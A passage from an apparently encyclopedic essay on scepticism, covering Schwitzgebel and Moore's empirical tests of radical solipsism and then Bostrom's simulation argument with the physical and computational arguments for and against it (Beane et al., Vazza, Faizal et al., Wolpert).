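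The items he had remembered also followed the rules. If part of the original list fit a rule he did not know at the time, the rest probably did too, and so it matched the list he was now looking at. Something had therefore preserved the items he had forgotten.

This reasoning works only if the remembered items are unlikely to fit such a rule by accident. The paper puts the chance at about one in a million, allowing for a billion possible rules. The estimate seems to count a remembered item as a match only if it is also in the right place on the list. If order does not matter, the chance for the seven numbers is nearer one in 2,600. But a billion rules is a very generous allowance. If the only candidates are the 9,000 fractions of the form one over a four-digit number, the chance falls to about one in 280 million.

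In a blog post on an earlier trial, Schwitzgebel (2011) writes that Alan Moore mistakenly told him the numbers came from 1/1939, after the year of G. E. Moore's proof. Schwitzgebel did the long division by hand, and the digits stopped matching after the sixth decimal place. On a hunch he tried 1/1938, and the digits matched to the sixtieth place.

The mistake counts against one possible solipsist explanation, that the stream of experience made up the rule when Alan Moore seemed to announce it, and that this somehow caused the earlier experience of hearing the list. In the trial, the announced rule was wrong, and the right one had not yet appeared in Schwitzgebel's experience.

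### Losing at chess

In the third experiment, Schwitzgebel played twenty games of chess against Alan Moore, with about five seconds for each move. Schwitzgebel describes himself as a very bad chess player. If nothing in the universe plays chess better than his conscious mind, he should have won about half of the games that had a winner. He lost 17 and won 2, and one ended in stalemate. Two equal players would get such a one-sided result less than once in a thousand matches of this length.

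Schwitzgebel considered whether he had wanted to lose, since losing would support the conclusion he hoped for. He noticed only a wish to win, and an unconscious wish to lose would itself refute radical solipsism. A solipsist might suggest that his opponent's winning plans were conscious but at the edge of his attention. People who play both sides of a game do something similar when they ignore White's plan while thinking for Black. But they can recall White's plan at will. If his opponent's plans had been in Schwitzgebel's mind in the same way, he should have been able to find them.

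He also considered whether he was dreaming. He could easily dream of losing at chess, but he thinks the moves in such dreams are vague or make no sense. In the experiment, specific moves surprised him, and he understood their strength only afterwards. Descartes could have replied that a person might also dream of understanding them. Schwitzgebel answers that this is a doubt about his ability to reason, which goes further than solipsism.

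### The laws a solipsist would need

Solipsists can accept many laws that connect one experience directly with another. For example, when I seem to move my eyes to the left, the scene shifts to the right, and when I seem to see a ball and reach for it, I feel something round. They may even accept that there are laws nobody has noticed, such as an exact rule for the colours of afterimages. Laurence Lafleur tried to refute solipsism in 1952 by assuming that a solipsist must know, or at least be able to know, all the laws of experience, but Schwitzgebel sees no reason to assume this.

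Schwitzgebel and Moore argue that the experiments would require much stranger laws. For example, 1867 and 3023 are prime and 1387 is not (it is 19 × 73), but 1867 looks no more like 3023 than like 1387. It looks even less like MMCCCXXXIII, which is also prime. The numerals labeled "prime" had nothing in common except that they stood for prime numbers, and Schwitzgebel was not aware of that when the labels appeared. A solipsist's law would have to depend on that fact anyway, for both Arabic and Roman numerals.

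Explaining the memory test would require a law that made a list he had heard appear later before his eyes, including the parts he had forgotten. This law would have to depend on the digits of 1/2012 in one case and the spelling of a speech in the other. Psychologists also describe meanings that affect people without their noticing, as when an advertisement brings back a loosely related memory. But they assume that brain processes cause this, and a radical solipsist does not believe that brains exist.

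The paper also calls it awkward that an experience should cause another one much later, with nothing in between. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a radical solipsist already has to accept such gaps in ordinary memory. Unless Schwitzgebel kept all seven numbers in mind the whole time, some of them left his stream of experience and came back, and the solipsist denies that anything outside that stream stored them. Someone who accepts this gap for the remembered numbers can hardly object to it for the forgotten ones. But one could equally conclude that ordinary memory is a reason to doubt radical solipsism, without any experiment.

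### Which solipsist the results count against

A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog doubted that an inference to the best explanation could ever defeat solipsism. Schwitzgebel replied that the empirical approach could be improved, but would always need some assumptions that a solipsist might reject. The most doubtful one here is that a stream of experience can contain nothing cleverer than the conscious mind that has it. This would follow if the conscious mind produced the stream. But Schwitzgebel had already granted that a solipsist need not claim that it does, since colours drift by when he closes his eyes, though he does not produce them. A solipsist can say the same of correct labels and good chess moves, and if nothing produces them, nothing has to be clever enough to do so.

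There is still a difference between the colours and the labels. The colours do not have to match anything, while the labels agreed with arithmetic, which would be very unlikely if the stream of experience took no account of arithmetic. Suppose a testable version of solipsism predicts that the spreadsheet will be right as often as the guesses were, which was 24 times in 40, or 60% of the time. Suppose realism predicts 95%, to allow for slips in the checking. The spreadsheet and the hand calculations agreed 38 times and disagreed twice, so the ratio of the likelihoods is

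(0.95³⁸ × 0.05²) / (0.6³⁸ × 0.4²) ≈ 600,000

in favour of realism. Someone who had thought this version of solipsism a thousand times more probable than realism should now think realism about 600 times more probable.

The ratio is 1 for a solipsist who gives every course of experience the same probability as realism does. This solipsist needs only one rule, that experience unfolds as it would if there were an external world. That rule covers all three experiments and any others, so there is no need for one odd law for primes and another for speeches. The paper's objection to strange laws works against solipsists who invent a new law after each bad result, but it does not apply here.

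Schwitzgebel and Moore call this version defective because it makes no predictions of its own, and in his 2024 book *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel says it only adds needless complexity. Needless complexity is a reason to think the hypothesis false only if needlessly complex hypotheses are less likely to be true. The experiments cannot show that they are, so the dispute is again about prior probabilities.

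*Science and Illusions* (2016) reaches a similar position without experiments. It argues that neither logic nor experience can exclude solipsism, but that science should reject it because it needs too many assumptions. A solipsist must explain what they see separately from what other people seem to report, while a realist can explain both with a single world. But a solipsist who copies the realist's predictions avoids this duplication.

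Even someone who accepts the argument can conclude from the results only that something exists beyond the stream of experience. According to the paper, it could be material or divine, an evil demon, a computer, or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel's own mind, provided that it can support intelligence. Vogel's argument about shapes is directed against the demon and computer possibilities, and the experiments add nothing to it. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel says that he has shown almost nothing about the nature of the external world except that it can support intelligence and keep some of its properties for a few hours. He doubts that anyone could start from there and establish the rest of the familiar world step by step.

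All three experiments set Schwitzgebel against another intelligence or a device made by one, and he is unsure whether this was an accident. Sober's example of a tide that goes out by the right amount while he sleeps suggests that a test could work without either.

Schwitzgebel went further and tentatively concluded that Alan Moore existed. In a note to the paper, Moore agreed, but was not sure he should accept that Schwitzgebel existed. Moore had won nearly all the games and had known the lists from the start, so neither experiment had shown him anything that surpassed his own mind. In the book, he proposed that they swap roles for a while.

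## The simulation argument and proposed physical tests, 2003 to 2026

Schwitzgebel and Moore's experiments could not distinguish an ordinary world from one inside a computer. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that we should take the computer seriously because of what we already believe about technology. Our descendants may one day have machines powerful enough to simulate their ancestors, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. If they ran many of these simulations, most people with experiences like ours would live in one. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true:

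1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it could run such simulations.
2. Any posthuman civilization is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but gives no figure. He has noticed that people often find it obvious which of the argument's three propositions is true, but disagree about which one.

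### Counting simulated people

Let f be the proportion of civilizations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, and N the average number of simulations of their past that these civilizations run. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the proportion of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

fN / (fN + 1)

If only one civilization in a thousand survives long enough to run simulations, but each survivor runs a million, then fN is 1,000 and 99.9% of these people live in simulations. The proportion can be small only if very few civilizations survive or the survivors run very few simulations.

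To conclude from a high proportion of simulated people that I am probably simulated, I need the principle of indifference that Pittard defends for Boltzmann brains. Some people object that we might belong to an early generation, before any simulations are run. Bostrom answers that simulated people cannot know their generation either, so if everyone guessed that they were early, almost everyone would be wrong. The argument also assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If it would not be, simulated people would have no experiences, so I could not be one of them.

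Bostrom accepts current science and argues from it that we have reason to accept one of his three alternatives, whereas a sceptic who appeals to a demon or a vat starts from doubt and asks for a reason to give it up. He grants that a few brains in vats might exist somewhere in a very large universe. As long as they were rare compared with brains in skulls, we would have no serious reason to suspect that we were among them.

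Bostrom's argument allows evidence to change the probability that we live in a simulation, and this is consistent with the equal-likelihood argument. Suppose I think two kinds of universe are equally probable. In one, every civilization destroys itself before it can run simulations, and its people see warning signs. In the other, every civilization survives and runs 1,000 faithful simulations of its own past, and nobody sees warning signs. Before I look for warning signs, the probability that I live in a simulation is just under a half. If I look and find none, it rises to 99.9%, because I have ruled out the universe without simulations. In the remaining universe, the odds that I am simulated are still 1,000 to 1, as they were before I looked, so the evidence has not helped to distinguish the simulated people from the people whose lives they copy.

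Critics have objected that the argument undermines its own evidence, as Carroll says of cosmological models full of Boltzmann brains. If we live in a simulation, what we have learned about computers may be true only of the simulated world. Bostrom replies that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence is genuine and leads to one of the three alternatives, and if we are in one, the alternative about simulations is true anyway. The reply works if that alternative is narrowed to the claim that we live in a simulation, since our living in one would not show that nearly everybody does.

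It protects only the claim that one of the three alternatives is true. To be confident that we are simulated, we need to estimate f and N for the world that contains the computer, and we can base those estimates only on the world we see. If the simulators are copying their own past, the two worlds should be alike. But Schwarz questions whether we have grounds for any prior opinion about the simulators' aims, and points out that their computers might have formed by chance.

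### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

Some observations would show that we live in a simulation. Bostrom's example is a window that pops up in front of you with a message saying that you do. He does not expect anyone to see one, because simulators advanced enough to simulate our world could prevent visible faults or edit the memories of anyone who noticed them. He attributes reports of glitches to hallucination, faulty memory and fraud. A physical test therefore needs some assumption about how the simulators work.

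Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, assume that the simulators work as physicists do today. To calculate how quarks behave inside a proton, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. Their grids are a few femtometres across, with neighbouring points a fraction of a femtometre apart. A femtometre is 10^−15 metres, a little more than the radius of a proton. Beane and colleagues suppose that someone has simulated our whole universe on a cubic grid of this kind, using the method that needs the least computation and none of the known corrections for errors introduced by the grid.

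On a cubic grid, a particle's energy depends on the direction in which it moves. If b is the distance between neighbouring points, the energy E of a particle of light with momentum (k₁, k₂, k₃) satisfies

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

in units that make the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal to 1. When b is tiny, this becomes the usual rule E² = k₁² + k₂² + k₃², and direction makes no difference. At very high energies it does. Each term on the right can be at most 1, so the right-hand side can reach 1 for a particle moving along an edge of the grid and 3 for one moving along the diagonal of a cube. The highest possible energy is therefore about 1.76/b along an edge and 2.63/b along the diagonal. (Physicists had also considered this kind of effect as an explanation of OPERA's fast neutrinos.)

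The most energetic particles we know of are cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space. Detectors record very few above about 10^20 electronvolts. Physicists expect this, because protons with more energy than that lose some of it in collisions with the radiation left over from the Big Bang. A grid would also set a maximum energy, of roughly 1/b. If the grid were too coarse, the most energetic rays that we observe could not exist. Beane and colleagues use this to set a limit on its spacing:

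1/b ≳ 10^11 GeV, or b ≲ 10^−12 femtometres

Any grid's spacing must therefore be no more than about a trillionth of the width of a proton. Precise measurements of the muon's magnetism gave a limit nearly 3,000 times weaker.

If the spacing is close to this limit, the grid itself helps cut off the spectrum, and the arrival directions of the most energetic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. If the grid is much finer, the collisions remove the rays that would have revealed it. A cubic pattern would be strong evidence for a grid, but not necessarily for a computer, because space might have that structure without being simulated. An even distribution would count against a cubic grid with a spacing near the limit, but not against a finer one.

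Beane and colleagues admit that corrections to the method would hide most of the signs they looked for, and that only the very earliest simulations would be likely to lack these corrections. They add that a simulator with finite resources must use a grid spacing above zero, so discovery remains possible in principle. They are right about simulators who use a grid, but the spacing could be too small for anyone inside the simulation to detect.

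Bostrom doubts that the simulators would use a uniform grid. Covering the whole visible universe with one would be extremely wasteful, and in the quark calculations, halving the spacing multiplies the computation required by about 64. He expects superintelligent simulators to use AI to invent plausible experiences from a rough model of each person's surroundings, and to alter instrument readings and data files if necessary. He also thinks it might be wiser not to carry out a conclusive test, if one were possible. As the philosopher Preston Greene has argued, simulators who wanted to study ordinary history might shut the simulation down once its inhabitants knew they were simulated.

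In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin published a study of quantum systems that ordinary computers seem unable to simulate efficiently, and some news reports called it proof that we are not living in a simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded in *Because you asked* that nobody had falsified the simulation hypothesis and that it remained unfalsifiable. Bostrom points out that the simulators could use quantum computers. At most, the study is evidence against a simulation that faithfully computes all of our physics on an ordinary computer.

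### What it would cost to simulate the Earth

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated whether any computer could simulate the universe we observe. A computer has to store information in some physical form, and physics limits both how much it can store and the minimum energy needed to change that information.

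Vazza takes the storage limit from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. To hold more information, a region needs more energy or more room. If you keep adding energy without adding room, the region eventually collapses into a black hole.

There is also a minimum cost for erasing a bit. A bit that might have been 0 or 1 becomes 0, which halves the number of states the memory could be in and so lowers its entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy must rise at least as much somewhere else, so the computer has to give off heat of at least

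kT ln 2

for each bit, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, this is about 2.6 × 10^−23 joules. Vazza multiplied it by the number of bits in each of three simulations.

| What the computer simulates | Bits | Minimum energy in joules |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 |
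| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 |
| The Earth in coarse detail | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 |

"Full detail" means down to the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres. Simulating the visible universe in full detail would take more than 10^30 times the energy it contains, which is about 2.7 × 10^71 joules. Simulating only the Earth in full detail would take an amount of energy comparable to what we would get by converting all the stars of a globular cluster into energy, and the computer would need about as much again for every step.

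These figures show that nobody in a universe like ours could simulate everything that might be happening in such a region. They are less persuasive as an estimate of what an accurate simulation of the Earth needs. Bekenstein's formula gives the most information a region could hold, and the Earth has only about 10^50 atoms, so Vazza's figure allows nearly 10^25 bits per atom. He accepts that fewer bits might be enough, but doubts that the number could be very much smaller.

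The coarse Earth leaves out anything too small for anyone to have detected. Vazza bases its resolution on the most energetic neutrino physicists have recorded, at about 10^17 electronvolts. Neutrinos pass through the planet, so he argues that the simulation must be fine enough everywhere to represent a wave of this energy, about 10^−23 metres long. Encoding this model once would take only as much energy as the sun gives off in two minutes, and a black hole about three nanometres across could store the information.

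Vazza rejects the coarse Earth because it would run too slowly. The computer must advance in steps of 4.1 × 10^−32 seconds to follow the neutrino, so one simulated second takes more than 10^31 steps. He assumes the fastest computer that physics allows, a black hole, which could perform at most about 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second on each bit. A single simulated second would then take at least 4 × 10^13 seconds, or more than a million years. Splitting the work among many processors would not help, because they would share the same energy and each would run more slowly.

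The people inside would not notice the delay, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down too, so it matters only to simulators who want results. Energy is a more serious difficulty. If the computer erased every bit at every step, simulating one second would take about 10^60 joules, several times the energy in the mass of the Milky Way. A computer can avoid much of this energy use by working reversibly, without erasing anything, but Vazza points out that error correction and some logical operations still require erasing bits.

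### Simulating only what people notice

Vazza grants in a footnote that the simulator could invent astronomers' data instead of simulating the distant universe. But a simulator that can invent what a telescope records can also invent what a neutrino detector records, without simulating the neutrinos' passage through the Earth. Vazza says this might work if all scientists were unconscious background characters who reported fake measurements, though they could equally well be conscious people looking at fake readings.

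Bostrom likewise says of Vazza's calculation that the simulation argument never required simulating every atom. The computer only has to make the world look real to the people in it, and it can fill in details when somebody looks, as many video games do. Bostrom's rough estimate, quoted in Gwern's *Simulation Inferences*, is that 10^33 to 10^36 operations would be enough to simulate a world. Simulating one second of Vazza's low-resolution Earth would take more than 10^82. Under the physical limits Vazza uses, a one-kilogram computer could perform 10^36 operations in far less than a second.

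Vazza objects that because people compare their experiences, the computer needs a consistent model of their shared world, which soon becomes too demanding once they do experiments. Consistency does take computation, but it need not take that much. For example, a simulator could make OPERA's muon records agree with the loose optical fibre by shifting all the times by the same amount, without tracking the atoms in the glass. Bostrom suggests that a simulator that made a mistake could edit people's memories or rerun the simulation from an earlier point.

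Vazza also says that his result applies only to simulators whose universe works like ours. He randomly generated a million imaginary universes, varying six physical constants over 40 orders of magnitude, and found many in which a computer could run the coarse simulation of Earth in real time on modest power. He did not check whether life could exist in those universes. If the simulators' physical laws were entirely different from ours, he thinks we could not guess what their computers can do, just as characters in the video game *Pac-Man* would measure energy in the game's "power pellets" and never suspect that gravity exists.

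Vazza's calculation does not apply to a simulator whose universe has different physics, but this possibility gives Bostrom's argument little support. Bostrom bases his claims about future computers on our own physics, which is no evidence of how many simulations people would run under other laws. The calculation also does not apply to simulators who compute only what people notice. They could live in a universe like ours, so Bostrom's argument would be unaffected, but more of our ordinary beliefs would be false. If Chalmers is right, a complete simulation of the Earth would contain a real, though computational, molten core, while a simulation of only what people noticed would contain just the seismograph readings.

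In 2026 the journal that had published Vazza's article printed a commentary on it by Edge and Brown. A blog post announcing the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, accepts that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one in full, but objects that Vazza had not addressed Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza (2026) joked on social media that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" for ever, and stood by his conclusion. His article makes a good case against a complete simulation run by people in a universe like ours, but Bostrom's argument does not require such a simulation.

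### Truths that no program can prove

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make the much stronger claim that it is logically impossible for our universe to be a simulation. They treat a complete theory of physics as a formal system, which is a list of axioms together with mechanical rules for proving things from them. They assume that the list is finite, that the axioms are consistent, and that the theory can express ordinary arithmetic. They then rely on three results from logic:

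- Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such system leaves some true statements unproved, and that it cannot prove its own consistency.
- Alfred Tarski proved that the system cannot define, in its own language, what it is for one of its statements to be true.
- Gregory Chaitin proved that there is a limit to the complexity it can establish. Beyond a certain length, it can never prove that the shortest program for some string of digits is longer than that.

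Faizal and colleagues state Chaitin's result too strongly, as if a formal system could not decide any sufficiently complex statement. Such a system can prove "A or not A" however complex A is. But they are still right that no mechanical procedure can prove every truth that a rich enough theory can express.

They conclude that a complete account of nature needs something no algorithm can supply, so they add to their theory an outside standard of truth that settles the undecidable statements. They hold that this standard operates in nature, and that a computer, which can only follow algorithms, could therefore reproduce only part of the universe. They also appeal to an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths no algorithm can prove.

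The mistake is to infer that a computer cannot run a system because it cannot prove every truth about it, as Redden (2025) explains in *Provability vs. Execution* using the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Yet a laptop can run any finite pattern for as many steps as you like, because it only has to count neighbours, not answer that question. In the same way, a computer could apply the laws of physics step by step without proving every truth about where they lead.

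Redden argues that an ordinary computer would be unable to simulate the universe only if nature's change from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem. Nobody has found a physical process that requires this. Faizal and colleagues cite real results about undecidable questions in physics, such as whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But the proof that this question is undecidable applies to infinitely large systems, and experimenters measure finite ones.

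It is also hard to see how experience could show that nature does something no algorithm can do. People make only a finite number of observations, and for any finite list of readings, there is a program that prints it. Even if our laws of physics did require something beyond algorithms, simulators in another universe might have machines that could provide it. The argument by Faizal and colleagues would exclude only an algorithmic simulation that reproduced everything in the universe, and only if nature contains something an algorithm cannot reproduce, which the argument assumes from the start.

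### A universe that simulates itself

David Wolpert, who also worked on the Boltzmann brain problem, used the theory of computation to reach the opposite conclusion. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), he proved that under certain assumptions a universe could contain a computer that simulates that universe, including the computer itself. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025.

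His model divides a universe into a computer and its surroundings. Time advances in steps, the laws leave nothing to chance, and the surroundings have a finite number of possible states. He then makes three further assumptions:

- A computer program could calculate the state of the whole universe at any later time from its state now.
- The computer in the universe can run any program, and its memory can always grow when it needs more.
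- Its users can load a program first and give it the data about its surroundings afterwards.

With a computer of this kind, a universe can simulate any other universe whose behaviour a program could calculate. It is harder to prove that a universe can simulate itself, because the computer has to predict its own behaviour, which depends on the program it is running to make the prediction. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation? (2022)* argues that simulating a universe from within is impossible, since the simulated universe would develop computers that simulated universes of their own, and the computer at the top would have to supply the resources for an endless series of simulations.

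Wolpert's proof uses a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Take any computable procedure that has the text of a program as one of its inputs. Kleene showed that some program gives the same results as the procedure does when applied to that program's own text. A well-known consequence is that someone can write a program that prints itself. Now let g(Δt, w, n) be the state of the whole universe after a time Δt, if the surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. By Kleene's theorem there is a program n* whose output is

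g(Δt, w, n*)

for every w. When n* stops, the computer's memory contains the state of the entire universe at time Δt, including the state of the computer at that time.

One of Wolpert's examples shows how this can happen without an infinite regress. The computer records the state of its surroundings at the start, then just counts until time Δt. It can easily work out what its own memory contained at Δt, because it was only counting. Afterwards it calculates what had happened to its surroundings by Δt. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, and describes another program that keeps calculating throughout.

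The computer can never finish by time Δt. If it did, its memory at that time would contain complete descriptions of both the surroundings and that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself.

The proof shows that self-simulation involves no contradiction, but not that it is possible in our universe. Wolpert says he is not asking whether our laws of physics permit such a computer, and accepts that cosmology might rule it out. The assumption about memory is the most doubtful, because a computer of fixed size and energy cannot keep adding memory if Bekenstein's limit holds. Wolpert also leaves open whether quantum mechanics, which forbids perfect copies of unknown quantum states, would prevent an exact self-simulation.

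His results concern complete simulations and put few restrictions on the simulators. Their universe may have any laws that allow a computer of the right kind. The simulators might even run our universe in encrypted form and lose the key, in which case they would see only noise and we would notice nothing. They could also edit what we observe. If the edits followed a rule that a program could carry out, the edited history would be as computable as an unedited one.

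Wolpert also argues that if a universe simulates itself, its inhabitants could not determine by experiment whether they are the people running the computer or the people inside it. It is then unclear how many times to count people who are both when calculating the probability that we are simulated. Bostrom deals with infinite universes by comparing the densities of simulated and unsimulated people, but we would still have to decide whether a person and an exact running copy are two observers or one. Müller would count them as a single self state.
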